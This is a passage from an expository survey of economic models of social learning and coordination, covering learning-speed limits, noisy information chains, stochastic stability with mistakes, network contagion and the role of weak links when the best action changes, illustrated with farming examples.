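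Their argument starts from the fact that an agent can always copy a neighbour, so she learns at least as fast as anyone she observes. In a connected network, everyone must therefore learn at the same rate. Suppose that rate were much faster than private signals alone could support. The actions an agent saw would soon be much stronger evidence than her own signals, and she would ignore her signals. If everyone did this, actions would stop carrying new information, and nobody could go on learning that fast. Cascades work in the same way, but here the effect is to slow learning instead of stopping it.

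The limit describes the distant future, but Huang and colleagues also calculated how often myopic agents on a line chose correctly in each of the first ten periods. In every period, they did so less often than a group of five agents who shared their signals with one another, however long the line was.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that even if a planner could dictate everyone's strategy, the slowest learner could not exceed a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the size or shape of the network. The limit therefore isn't due to selfishness, although nobody in equilibrium acts for the sake of informing others. To be right almost always, an agent has to go along with her neighbours when they all agree, even against her own signals, but her choices inform others only if they reflect those signals. The proof covers agents who use rules of thumb and agents whose signals are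 correlated. It also covers strategies that involve chance, so no pattern of mistakes, however well designed, can lift the limit.

A planner can get arbitrarily close to the limit in a large connected network. In a complete network, she could tell each agent to follow their own past signals whenever those clearly favour one action, and otherwise to take the previous period's most popular action. Agents following this rule ignore one another most of the time.

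The limit on how fast rational agents can learn is higher if they see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions. Brandl finds that this higher limit depends on the largest number of neighbours anyone has, so a million farmers who each watch four others still can't learn at a speed that reflects the size of their society.

### When nobody knows how noisy the messages are

Payoff-sensitive mistakes lead a society to the truth only if people know how to interpret them. The proof by Goeree and colleagues assumes that everybody knows λ. That was reasonable in their laboratory, where participants seemed to attribute roughly the right error rates to one another, once the model allowed for the extra weight they gave their own ball. People may have a much poorer idea of how often news is wrong after many others have passed it on.

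Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study a farmer who hears about the new variety through many separate chains of people. Each chain starts from an independent source and has T steps. At each step, a bad report turns into a good one with probability $\mu_{01}$, and a good report turns into a bad one with probability $\mu_{10}$. If the variety is really good, the share of good reports that reaches her is higher than if it is bad, by

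$$M^T,\qquad M=1-\mu_{01}-\mu_{10}$$

With errors of 10 per cent in each direction, M is 0.8. After twenty steps, she should expect 50.6 per cent good reports if the variety is good and 49.4 per cent if it is bad, a difference of only about 1.2 percentage points. If she knows the error rates exactly, she can still detect this difference with enough sources. When no messages get lost, she needs on the order of $1/M^{2T}$ sources, which is about 90 for ten steps and 7,500 for twenty.

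Now suppose she isn't quite sure of the error rates. She hears from millions of sources, and 50.6 per cent of the reports are good. The variety may be good, or it may be bad, with $\mu_{01}$ at 10.2 per cent and $\mu_{10}$ at 9.8 (figures calculated from the formulas of Jackson and colleagues). More sources won't help her, because they only make the 50.6 per cent figure more precise. As the chains get longer, ever smaller differences in the error rates can explain what she hears. Jackson and colleagues prove that if she has any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, however narrow, her belief returns to where it started as the distance grows, no matter how fast the number of sources grows.

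If people are more likely to pass on good news than bad, the number of reports that arrive is itself evidence. But slight uncertainty about the ratio of the error rates makes that number as hard to interpret as the reports' contents.

People near the sources can still learn a good deal, so two perfectly rational farmers who started with the same opinion can end up disagreeing because one lives further from the research station. The distant farmer's best hope is to hear reports that have travelled different, known distances. She could compare reports after ten steps with reports after eleven to estimate how messages change along the way, then correct for those changes.

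## Mistakes in coordination games

The apple growers wanted the better variety whatever anybody else planted. Farmers who lend one another trailers also have to consider what their neighbours use, because a trailer is useful only if its coupling fits the borrower's tractor. A farmer may know which of two couplings is better and still buy the other because her neighbours have it. When farmers already know this, they learn nothing new from one another's mistakes, but many mistakes at the same time can change which coupling everyone else has reason to buy.

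### Two couplings

Suppose a farmer borrows from each neighbour equally often, and each season she earns the average of these payoffs:

| Her coupling | Neighbour has A | Neighbour has B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 |

Two farmers earn most when both use B, but A works passably with a B trailer, whereas B hardly works with an A trailer. This is a *coordination game*, in which each action is the best reply to itself. Every season the farmer looks at what her neighbours used last season and picks the coupling that would earn her the most if they used the same ones again. If a share s of them used A, she expects to earn 3 + s with A and 5 − 4s with B, so A is better once s exceeds 0.4.

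This threshold is called q. If u(X, Y) is the payoff from using X with a neighbour who has Y, then

$$q=\frac{u(B,B)-u(A,B)}{[u(B,B)-u(A,B)]+[u(A,A)-u(B,A)]}$$

The numerator, here 2, is what a farmer loses by using A when her neighbours use B. The other term in the denominator, here 3, is what she loses by using B when they use A.

An action is *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply when half of one's neighbours take each action. Coupling A is risk-dominant because q is below one half, although everyone would earn more if they all had B. With the other payoffs unchanged, B would be risk-dominant only if two B-users earned more than 6 each, one and a half times what two A-users earn.

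Without mistakes, "all A" and "all B" are both absorbing states, which the farmers never leave once they reach them. Lock-in at "all A" persists even when the farmers know all the facts, because a farmer who switched alone would reduce their payoff from 4 to 1.

### Two conventions side by side

Both couplings can also survive, each in a different part of a network. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, calls a group *p-cohesive* if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in it. The two actions can coexist exactly when the A-users form a q-cohesive group and the B-users form a (1 − q)-cohesive one. Here, at least 40 per cent of each A-user's neighbours must have A, and at least 60 per cent of each B-user's neighbours must have B.

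Suppose there are two villages of ten farmers, one using A and the other B, and all the farmers in a village are neighbours. If each farmer also has five neighbours in the other village, 9 of a B-user's 14 neighbours (64 per cent) use B, and both conventions last. With six neighbours in the other village, she is indifferent between A and B. With seven, only 9 of her 16 neighbours (56 per cent) use B, and the whole B village switches to A the next season. The A village would keep using A even if all twenty farmers were neighbours.

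The clover and barley villages could stay different only because their crops were equally good, but these two villages can differ even though everybody can see that one earns more. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) uses such splits to define communities. Two people belong to the same community if they behave alike in every convention the network can support.

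On a ring the split can't last. A B-user at the edge of her group has one neighbour who uses B and one who doesn't, but she needs 60 per cent of her neighbours to use B in order to stay with it. She switches, which puts the next farmer in the same position.

Morris defines the *contagion threshold* of an infinite network as the largest q at which an action can spread from some finite group to everybody through best replies alone. The threshold is 1/2 on a line. On a square grid, it is 1/4 if people have four neighbours, 3/8 if they have eight and 5/12 if they have 24 (everyone within two steps in each direction, diagonals included). Coupling A, with q at 0.4, could therefore take over only the last of these grids. On the other two, it would not reach everybody, however large the first group of adopters.

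The threshold is never above one half. If people adopt only when more than half of their neighbours have done so, each new adopter removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than she adds. A finite group of initial adopters starts with a finite number of these links, so the spread must stop. Coupling B needs 60 per cent of a farmer's neighbours, so it can't spread in this way on any network.

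Morris also proves that the two actions can coexist whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold, as long as the number of people within n links of someone doesn't grow exponentially with n. Many real networks may satisfy this condition, since friends of friends tend to be friends already.

### Counting the mistakes

If each farmer makes a mistake with a small probability ε every season, any state can follow any other, so no convention is permanent. In the long run, the population spends a definite fraction of seasons in each state. A state is *stochastically stable* if its fraction does not shrink to zero as ε does. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, brought this way of choosing between conventions into economics in 1993.

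Weidenholzer's (2010) survey of the field, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives an example with a q of 0.4 and 101 agents who all meet one another, so each has 100 neighbours. Starting from "all B", about 40 agents must slip in the same season before the others prefer A. With fewer slips, B is still everyone's best reply, and the slips disappear within a season. Leaving "all A" takes about 60 simultaneous slips, because B is the best reply only when at least 60 per cent of an agent's neighbours play it.

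The probability that 40 particular agents all make a mistake is ε⁴⁰, and for 60 it is ε⁶⁰. The population is therefore about ε⁻²⁰ times as likely to move from B to A as to move back. At ε = 0.01, this ratio is 10⁴⁰. As ε approaches zero, the fraction of time spent at A approaches one, so only "all A" is stochastically stable.

This argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When everyone meets everyone, it takes less than half the population to establish a risk-dominant action and more than half to dislodge it. The actions' payoffs matter only through q. So the farmers end up with the worse coupling, and if they had started with the better one, trembles would have made them switch.

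In Young's version, two players from opposite sides of a market, such as a buyer and a seller, meet in every period. Each has seen only a sample of recent encounters and plays the best reply to it. In a game with two actions, this process also settles on the risk-dominant convention.

If all 101 farmers revise every season and make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, the average wait for the move from B to A is more than 10⁵⁰ seasons, by the binomial formula. As Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, when a large population mixes uniformly, the outcome depends on history for any realistic length of time. Kandori and his colleagues had made the same point about the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that independent mistakes would never replace it because so many people use it.

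Trembles also produce little diversity while the farmers wait. At ε = 0.01, two farmers picked at random have different couplings about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for 101 random copiers who made one error for every hundred acts of copying. The copiers are more diverse because they can copy each other's errors, which farmers who play the best reply ignore. All 101 farmers have the same coupling in 36 per cent of seasons at ε = 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.001 and 99 per cent at 0.0001.

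### Neighbours on a ring

Ellison placed the same farmers in a ring, where each plays only with her two neighbours. Suppose everybody uses B and two adjacent farmers switch to A by mistake in the same season. Each now has one neighbour using A, which is half of her neighbours and more than the 40 per cent she needs, so both keep it. The farmers on either side of the pair also have one neighbour using A, so they switch too. The group grows by two every season and covers a ring of 101 farmers in fifty seasons.

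Later slips don't reverse the spread. If a farmer in the middle of the group slips back to B, each of her neighbours still has another neighbour with A, so they keep A and she returns to it the next season. To destroy the A convention, at least one farmer in every adjacent pair would have to slip at once, which means at least 51 of the 101 farmers.

The wait for A is now at most of the order of ε⁻² instead of ε⁻⁴⁰. At ε = 0.01, some pair of adjacent farmers slips together about once in a hundred seasons. The actual wait is shorter, because a single slip can spread. In Weidenholzer's version, farmers revise at different times, so a neighbour may switch to A before the farmer who slipped corrects herself. If everyone revises at once, a single slip still spreads, but in alternate fields. The farmer returns to B just as both her neighbours take up A, and the next season she goes back to A because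 they are using it. Patterns from different slips fill one another's gaps. With ε = 0.01, a calculation along these lines gives about 11 seasons until half the farmers use A and about 21 until nine in ten do.

The ring and the complete network reach the same convention, but the ring does so within a farmer's working life and the complete network practically never does. In a ring with k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread, so the wait is at most of order ε⁻ᵏ whatever the ring's size. A larger ring takes longer to cross, but it also has more places where a spread can start.

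Small villages also speed up the switch from B to A, even when A cannot spread from one village to another. Suppose there are ten separate villages of ten people, all using B and each making a mistake 1 per cent of the time. A village switches to A when four people make mistakes at once, which takes about 500,000 seasons on average, and all ten villages have switched after about 1.5 million. Switching back requires seven simultaneous mistakes in the same village, which takes about 860 billion seasons. Morris cites a similar result that Young published in 1998: if everyone belongs to some small close-knit group, the risk-dominant action takes hold quickly even when the groups have no contact. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* (2018) describes the usual mechanism as a *local foothold* from which the innovation then spreads.

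Contact between villages can make the later steps easier. If two of a farmer's eleven neighbours live in a village that already has A, three slips in her own village will convert it, whereas it would take at least five if those two still had B. Ellison (2000) analyses this effect in *Basins of Attraction*. Change is faster when it can pass through a series of stable intermediate states. For the ten separate villages, those states last hundreds of thousands of seasons, so an observer could easily mistake a half-finished transition for permanent diversity.

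A star behaves differently from all of these. Suppose twenty farmers revise one at a time in random order, and the nineteen outer farmers each have only the middle farmer as a neighbour. If the middle farmer slips from B to A, each outer farmer switches to A when she next revises. The middle farmer keeps A if at least eight of them have switched before her own next turn. She is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so this happens with probability 12/20. A slip from A to B lasts only if at least twelve outer farmers switch before her turn, which has probability 8/20. One slip can therefore end either convention, so the number of slips needed doesn't determine which is more common. When slips are rare, all twenty farmers use A about 60 per cent of the time and B about 40 per cent, and they are seldom split between the two.

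### What if people slip more in one convention?

All this assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman object that nothing guarantees this. Weidenholzer illustrates their objection with the same 101 agents. Suppose people in the worse convention, A, are dissatisfied and make mistakes with probability ε, while those in the better convention, B, make them only with probability ε². Leaving "all A" still takes 60 mistakes, which has a probability of order ε⁶⁰. Leaving "all B" still takes only 40, but the probability is now of order ε⁸⁰. When ε is small, "all B" is therefore harder to leave, and the better convention becomes the stochastically stable one.

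Weidenholzer's description of this as making mistakes twice as often understates how different the two rates have to be. At ε = 0.01, the dissatisfied farmers make mistakes a hundred times as often as the satisfied ones. Doubling the rate in one convention wouldn't change which one is stochastically stable, because a constant factor can't make up for twenty extra powers of ε. At a fixed error rate, a smaller difference is enough for the reversal. By a rough calculation, if B-users make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, A-users would have to make them nearly 5 per cent of the time before the population spent most of its time at B. The rarer mistakes are, the larger this ratio has to be.

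Kim and Wong found another weakness in the model where everyone meets. An option that nobody would choose deliberately can decide the long-run outcome. For example, a third coupling, C, might be worse than the other two in all circumstances but damage tractors with coupling A so badly that anyone who might meet even one C-user prefers B. A single mistaken choice of C then tips the whole population from A to B.

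Neither objection holds for the ring if it is large enough. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi showed that when an action can spread from a small group, the number of slips needed to start it spreading stays fixed, while the number needed to dislodge it grows with the population. In the ring of 101, if slips from B again have probability ε², the two adjacent slips that let A spread count as four, while leaving A takes at least 51. Weidenholzer shows that adding a coupling like C doesn't help B either. One slip to C converts a few neighbours to B, but they return to A because of the A-users further away.

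With more than two actions, the ring and the complete network can select different conventions. Young constructed a three-action game in which B prevails on the complete network but A prevails on a ring where each player has two neighbours. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer found a game with more actions in which players on a ring use different actions in the stochastically stable states. Rare mistakes can therefore leave lasting diversity in a coordination game, but not in the two-action games that most of this literature covers.

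### How people actually deviate

Bergin and Lipman's objection means that the choice of convention depends on how people actually make mistakes. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* reports a laboratory experiment in which players departed from the best reply less often when the loss from doing so was larger, which is evidence for payoff-sensitive mistakes over trembles. Such mistakes strengthen the case for A in the example, because a slip loses 3 in the A convention and only 2 in the B convention. Leaving A takes more slips than leaving B, and each slip is also less likely. If every unit of loss divides the odds of a slip by the same factor, leaving A requires slips with a total loss of 60 × 3 = 180, against 40 × 2 = 80 for leaving B.

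The reversal requires the opposite pattern, with more mistakes where mistakes lose people more. The experiment offers some support for this too. Mäs and Nax found that departures also varied with people's recent payoffs, in a way they relate to trial and error. If farmers who earn 4 experiment more than farmers who earn 5, this favours the B convention. It is unclear how strong this effect would be outside the laboratory, since farmers who have only ever earned 4 may not think they are doing badly.

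Mäs and Nax found little sign that mistakes cluster in time or among neighbours. This matters for the waiting times, because the figure of 10⁵⁰ seasons comes from multiplying forty independent probabilities. If a dealer delivered the wrong coupling to the whole district, a single mistake could bring about the same change in an afternoon. Laboratory experiments don't usually include a shared cause like this, so they may miss clustering that occurs elsewhere.

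Some people also deviated more than others. This makes it easier for a different choice to start spreading on a ring, where a few neighbours who deviate often are enough. It helps much less in a complete network, because 40 people have to deviate at the same time and most of them will rarely do so.

More recent work suggests that error rates also depend on the other decisions people face. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) assume that people perceive payoffs imprecisely and spend their limited attention where it is most useful. Someone who faces only similar games can therefore learn to notice small differences between them. As this predicts, subjects coordinated more often when payoffs came from a narrower range, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of noise. People in two villages facing the same choice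 of couplings might make mistakes at different rates because their other decisions differ. A model that derives the error rate from the current payoffs alone would not capture this difference.

### When the better convention wins

Who plays with whom affects which convention people reach, even without a long wait for mistakes. In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had subjects repeatedly play a three-player game with a better convention and a safer, risk-dominant one. Subjects in fixed groups of three quickly settled on the better convention, while those playing with neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. The theory of contagion would predict this, because a closed group can keep to the better action once it has started, while on a circle the safer action can spread from any nearby group that uses it.

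*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, which reports a later set of experiments, confirmed that the better convention did worse on the circle than in closed groups, but the size of the neighbourhood on the circle made no difference in the long run. The theory predicts that larger neighbourhoods delay the arrival of the risk-dominant action, because more people have to make a mistake at the same time. An experiment is a weak test of this prediction, though, if some subjects choose each action at the start, because the risk-dominant action can then spread without mistakes.

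How the farmers decide also matters. So far they have calculated best replies, which makes them cautious because they consider the risk of meeting a neighbour with the other coupling. Suppose instead that a hundred farmers meet in random pairs each season and then all copy whoever earned most. If everyone has A and two farmers who meet have both switched to B by mistake, those two earn 5 while the others earn 4, and everybody copies them. To leave B, at least one farmer in each of the fifty pairs would have to switch by mistake, since a single remaining pair of B-users would still earn the most. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that this kind of imitation, with random meetings, leads to the better convention. Weidenholzer reports that imitation can also do so in some models with fixed neighbours.

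These farmers do better than the ones who calculate best replies, even though they know less. They do better because they ignore risk. The two B-users look successful partly because they happened to meet each other, and a more careful observer would have allowed for that luck.

People can also escape the worse convention by changing their neighbours. In models where agents choose a location as well as an action, someone surrounded by A-users can move to a place where people use B, so the A locations empty out. Similar results hold when agents choose their neighbours and each link has a cost. In two of the models that Weidenholzer reviews, the risk-dominant action prevails when links are cheap and the better action prevails when they are expensive. One reason is that when links cost enough, people keep none with neighbours who use the other action, so it no longer matters to them how badly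 B works with A. In a third model, the risk-dominant action also prevails when links are cheap, but either convention can prevail when they are expensive.

Peski's *Small Group Coordination* studies agents on a network who can switch actions together in small groups whenever the switch benefits every member of the group. In the long run, all agents take either the risk-dominant action or the one with the higher payoff, depending on the network. In general, the ability of small groups to coordinate may make the better outcome less likely.

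If some farmers can't move, or the village that uses B has no more land, those who remain continue to use A. In that case, which Anwar analysed, both conventions can persist in the long run despite the trembles, with one village earning 5 and the other 4.

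## When the best action changes: strong links, weak links and trembles

In every model so far, the better action stays better for ever. But a crop that does best today may fail when a new pest arrives, and if everyone has rightly settled on it, nobody is growing the alternative. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, ask which networks let people notice such a change. They find that the best networks include *weak links*, a term from the sociologist Mark Granovetter for contacts who exchange news only now and then. Their model first appeared in 2023, and Acemoglu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still lists the May 2024 revision as a working paper.

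### A better crop that keeps changing

Farmers again choose between clover and barley. At any moment, one crop earns exactly 1 more than the other. At random times, which come at rate λ, the better crop is chosen again by a fair coin flip, so about half of these *redraws* leave it unchanged. The farmers don't see the redraws. With λ = 1, redraws are one unit of time apart on average.

News travels in three ways:

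- A *strong link* shows two farmers everything the other plants and earns, at once. Each farmer may also gain a conformity payoff of τ for every strongly linked neighbour who grows the same crop.
- A *weak link* is usually idle. At rate γ, one weak link somewhere in the society shows the farmers at its two ends what the other grows and earns. Chance picks it from the links that are ready for use and join farmers with different crops. It then rests for a time of 1/φ on average.
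- Trembles strike the whole society at rate ε, each affecting one randomly chosen farmer.

Luck plays no part in the harvest, so a farmer who sees what both crops earn at the same time knows for certain which is better. She learns nothing about this from her own crop's earnings alone, because only the gap between the crops stays constant, and a poor year for clover may be a poor year for barley too.

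### Why agreement hides the change

Suppose two strongly linked farmers grow different crops. Each sees both yields, so both know which crop is better, and the one with the worse crop gains 1 by switching. She loses at most τ in conformity payoff for each strong neighbour. If nobody has more than $d_{\max}$ strong neighbours and τ is at most $1/d_{\max}$, her total loss can't exceed 1, so she switches. The same argument applies to every pair along a chain of strong links, so all farmers on the chain grow the same crop.

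Now suppose they all grow clover and a redraw makes barley the better crop. Nobody has a barley yield to compare with her own. All a farmer knows is how long ago she last saw both. If clover was better then, the probability that it is still better after a time t is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}e^{-\lambda t}$$

because with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ there has been no redraw, and after any redraw the two crops are equally likely to be better. With λ = 1 her confidence falls to 68 per cent after one unit of time and 52.5 per cent after three. It never falls below one half, so she never has a reason to switch. If anything, her neighbours' steadiness reassures her, since anyone who had tried barley and found it better would have kept it. Only a tremble or a weak link can bring her the news.

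Without weak links, everything depends on whether a tremble comes before the next redraw, which has probability ε/(λ + ε). If it does, the farmer who slipped sees what both crops earn, as do her neighbours, and the whole chain moves to the better crop. If it doesn't, the farmers still grow whatever they grew before the last redraw, and they are right half the time. The long-run share of farmers with the better crop is therefore at most

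$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda+\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(\lambda+\varepsilon)}$$

With λ = 1, this ceiling is 0.505 at ε = 0.01 and 0.75 at ε = 1. Even a society that learns instantly and perfectly does hardly better than one that chooses by coin toss, unless someone makes a mistake about as often as the best action changes. A connected network reaches the ceiling exactly. A network split into two separate halves falls short, with a share of 0.67 at ε = 1, because only one half learns from each tremble.

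A stronger wish to match makes things worse. If τ exceeds $1/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of strong neighbours anyone has, a farmer who grows barley by mistake and finds that it is better will still go back to clover. Nobody ever changes crop for good, and the share is exactly one half. For values of τ in between, both crops may survive among strongly linked farmers. At τ = 0.4, for instance, a farmer knowingly keeps the worse crop if at least three more of her neighbours grow it than grow the better one, because switching would gain her 1 from the better crop but lose her at least 1.2 from matching fewer neighbours.

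### Replacing a strong link with a weak one

Acemoglu and colleagues show that slower communication between two farmers hurts them, even though it can preserve some disagreement. Suppose both grow the wrong crop. If a strong link joins them, a tremble by either one corrects both. If the link is weak, the tremble corrects only the farmer who trembled, and the other keeps growing the wrong crop until the link is next used or she trembles herself.

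For a link that needs no rest, with λ, γ and ε all equal to 1, the share falls from 0.75 to 10/14, or about 0.71 (calculated here from the model's rates). As γ approaches zero, the share falls to 0.67, the value for two farmers with no link.

While the two grow different crops, one of them is always right, whichever crop a redraw makes best. But the first time they use the link, they end up growing the same crop, and from then on they are as unable to notice a change as a strongly linked pair. Weak links help only if there are enough of them that using one doesn't eliminate all the diversity.

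### The trade-off for islands

A society of farmers may be spread over several islands, with strong links within each island and only weak links between them. Farmers on the same island always grow the same crop, but the crop may differ between islands. How much of the time is such a society mixed?

A uniform society becomes mixed only if a redraw leaves it with the wrong crop, which has probability 1/2, and a tremble then comes before the next redraw. Write p for the probability that a mixed society becomes uniform between one redraw and the next. Balancing the two flows gives

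$$\text{share of time mixed}\approx\frac{1}{1+2p(\lambda+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$$

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 5 per cent at p = 0.1, 33 per cent at p = 0.01 and 98 per cent at p = 0.0001. When trembles are rare, the society is uniform most of the time even if its chance of reaching full agreement is small, because its chance of leaving full agreement is far smaller.

So weak links mustn't be used too often, or every island soon hears the news and the diversity disappears. If they are used rarely, though, the news reaches few people. With 100 equal islands and one use per redraw on average, each use corrects a hundredth of the population. While the society stays mixed, about 51 per cent of farmers are then right. (Acemoglu and colleagues put the gain among many equal islands at the order of γ/(γ + λ), but each use informs only one island, so the gain should also be divided by the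 number of islands.)

Islands of unequal size can avoid this problem. If one island holds 91 per cent of the farmers and nine others hold 1 per cent each, a single report to the big island corrects almost everyone, even if the small islands continue to disagree.

### A large core and many outer farmers

The extreme case of this idea is the network that Acemoglu and colleagues call a star. Its centre is a large *core* of strongly linked farmers, instead of the single farmer in the stars of earlier sections. Each outer farmer has one weak link to the core and no strong links.

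They prove that for any network there is a star of the same size that does at least as well, in the limit of very rare trembles, if resting times are either extremely short or extremely long. When resting times are negligible, every use of a weak link corrects exactly one island, so the sizes of the islands and the arrangement of the weak links don't affect how the number of islands with the right crop changes. The best network then puts nearly everybody on the island that has the right crop most often and leaves a single farmer on each of the others. The large island does best if every weak link leads to it, because any report about a difference then reaches it directly.

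Their second result is that the share choosing correctly approaches 1 as the society grows, if the outer farmers become very numerous but remain a vanishing fraction of the population, and if the rates satisfy φ ≪ λ ≪ γ. In the proof, γ/λ grows in proportion to $m^{1/2}$ and φ/λ shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/4}$, where m is the number of outer farmers.

To see why it works, suppose that at least one ready link always joins the core to an outer farmer with the other crop. Whenever the core has the wrong crop, such a farmer has the right one, and her report arrives at rate γ. Weak links then do for the core what trembles did for the society without them, so the core is right a fraction

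$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2(\lambda+\gamma)}$$

of the time. Take a million farmers, 10,000 of them outer ones, with λ = 1, γ = 100 and φ = 0.1. The core is right 99.5 per cent of the time and the society as a whole about 99 per cent, even if the outer farmers do no better than chance. Without weak links the ceiling was 50.5 per cent at ε = 0.01.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Nobody in the model experiments, although Acemoglu and colleagues describe the outer farmers as doing the experimentation. An outer farmer, like everyone else, keeps her crop until news arrives. In the example, her link carries news about once in a hundred units of time. She grows whichever crop was better when she last heard, and it is still the better one little more than half the time. Outer farmers differ from one another because some last heard from the core when clover was better and others when barley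 was.

At the start, though, everyone grows the same crop, say barley, so only a tremble can create a difference. Suppose clover is now better and someone in the core plants it by mistake. The whole core switches to clover, and the outer farmers begin to follow one by one through their weak links. Before all of them have switched, barley becomes the better crop again. An outer farmer who still grows barley informs the core, which switches back. The outer farmers who had already switched keep growing clover because their links are inactive, so some outer farmers now grow barley and others grow clover.

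If links could be used again immediately, the core would start converting the clover growers back right away. No clover growers would be left if barley stayed ahead for longer than clover had, which happens about half the time. This is why φ has to be small compared with λ. But φ can't be zero, because then every link would work only once and the core would eventually hear nothing.

Trembles are also the only way to restore diversity if the society becomes uniform again. A star of fixed size will eventually become uniform, so as trembles become rarer, its share falls back to one half, like that of any other network. The share therefore approaches 1 only if the society grows large before trembles become too rare. In the example with 10,000 outer farmers, a return to uniformity is very unlikely. One crop would have to stay ahead for roughly 50 units of time, but a lead usually lasts about two.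 By a rough calculation, the chance that any one lead lasts long enough is about 1 in 70 billion. A single tremble would probably be enough to start diversity that lasts almost indefinitely.

The outer farmers get little out of this. One of them could go from being right about half the time to 99.5 per cent of the time by forming a strong link to the core. But if all of them did so, the society would be back at 50.5 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues take the links as given, so the model doesn't explain why anybody would stay at the edge.

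### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that trembles are rare. Because ε is a rate for the whole society, a value of 0.01 means one slip anywhere in the society for every hundred redraws. Earlier sections let each farmer slip in one season out of a hundred. If 400 farmers do so and a redraw comes every ten seasons on average, there are about 40 slips per redraw. The ceiling without weak links is then 0.988, and it gets closer to 1 as the society grows. The model's pessimistic conclusion about strong links is therefore justified only if slips are extremely rare, or if people don't slip independently and larger societies have no more useful slips than small ones.

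The model also assumes that one comparison reveals the truth. Suppose instead that a report from an outer farmer points to the better crop only six times in ten, as a single harvest did in the Bala–Goyal examples. Two units of time after the core last knew the truth, its odds in favour of its own crop have fallen to 1.31. One contrary report divides them by 1.5, to 0.88, and the entire core switches, even though four reports in ten would be contrary if its crop were still the better one. In a fast core, one unlucky harvest could mislead nearly everyone. A more cautious core would need several reports, and the better crop might change while it waited for them.

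In the main model farmers look only at present payoffs, so they never try a crop to learn about it. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their results to farmers who make a decision once per unit of time on average and give each later decision β times the weight of the one before. They prove that nobody experiments if

$$\beta<\frac{\tau d_{\min}}{2+\tau d_{\max}}$$

The theorem covers only farmers with very little patience. Strongly linked farmers are sure to follow the better crop only if $\tau d_{\max}$ is at most 1, and then the bound on patience is at most 1/3. A larger τ raises the bound, but once τ exceeds $1/d_{\min}$ nobody ever changes crop. In the star, the outer farmers have no strong neighbours, so $d_{\min}$ is zero and the theorem covers no farmer with any concern for the future. An outer farmer who has heard nothing for a long time would expect to lose almost nothing by trying the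 other crop, so she would probably try it if she cared at all about later seasons. Farmers in a strongly linked network might do the same if their wish to match is weak. The star would then have a second source of diversity but a smaller advantage over other networks.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, a limitation that Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Imagine a connected network of strong links that includes one farmer who loves clover too much ever to give it up and another who feels the same about barley. Whatever the other farmers grow, at least one of them has a neighbour growing the crop she doesn't. She sees when that crop becomes better, and the change then spreads along the strong links. Two stubborn farmers could keep all the others growing the better crop, without weak links or trembles.

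There is little direct evidence on whether a society whose members are joined by weak links notices more quickly that its best action has changed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite biological studies, including one in which genetically diverse beehives kept a steadier temperature, and a study of LinkedIn users in which weaker ties helped people find jobs up to a point. None of these studies tests the question directly, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave it to future work.

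### When people can pay for fresh evidence

A farmer in the weak-links model becomes less sure of her crop as time passes, but nothing leads her to prefer the other one. If she regularly received private signals, an unfavourable one could eventually change her choice. In the apple growers' herd, the odds in favour of the popular variety stopped at 2.5, and an unfavourable signal could only halve them. Suppose there is now a 1 per cent chance that the better variety changes between one farmer and the next. If everyone goes on copying, the odds fall below 2 after 13 more farmers. From then on, a farmer with an unfavourable signal follows it, so choices become informative again. Giuseppe Moscarini, Marco Ottaviani and Lones Smith proved in 1998 that every cascade must end in this way when the best action keeps changing.

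*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2022) examines how well such a society does in the long run. In each period a new generation of agents arrives, and each agent sees a few randomly chosen past actions, but not their results, and may pay for a private signal before choosing. In equilibrium some agents must keep paying. If none did, past actions would become unrelated to the current best action, and a newcomer would rather pay for a signal than copy them.

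Suppose each farmer sees one choice from the previous season, and the better crop has a 1 per cent chance of changing each season. Choosing the better crop is worth 1, and a perfect test costs 0.1. By the formula of Lévy and colleagues, about 8 per cent of farmers then buy the test and the rest copy. The copiers are right 90 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.9 on average. Those who buy the test are always right, but they also earn 0.9 after paying for it, the same as a farmer with nobody to observe would earn. Copying can't earn more than this, because then nobody would buy the test.

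Seeing two past choices doesn't help either. Suppose farmers copy when the two choices agree and pay for a signal only when they differ. If signals are right 80 per cent of the time and very few farmers grow clover, the number growing it is multiplied by about 1.6 in a season when clover is better and by about 0.4 when barley is. One season of each leaves about 64 per cent of them, so clover tends to die out even though it is the better crop half the time. The farmers would end up all growing the same crop, and would keep growing it even when the other was better. To prevent this, some farmers must pay for a signal even when the choices they see agree, and that uses up the gain from copying. If the state never changed, seeing two past choices would be enough for people to learn the truth eventually, as Abhijit Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg showed in 2004.

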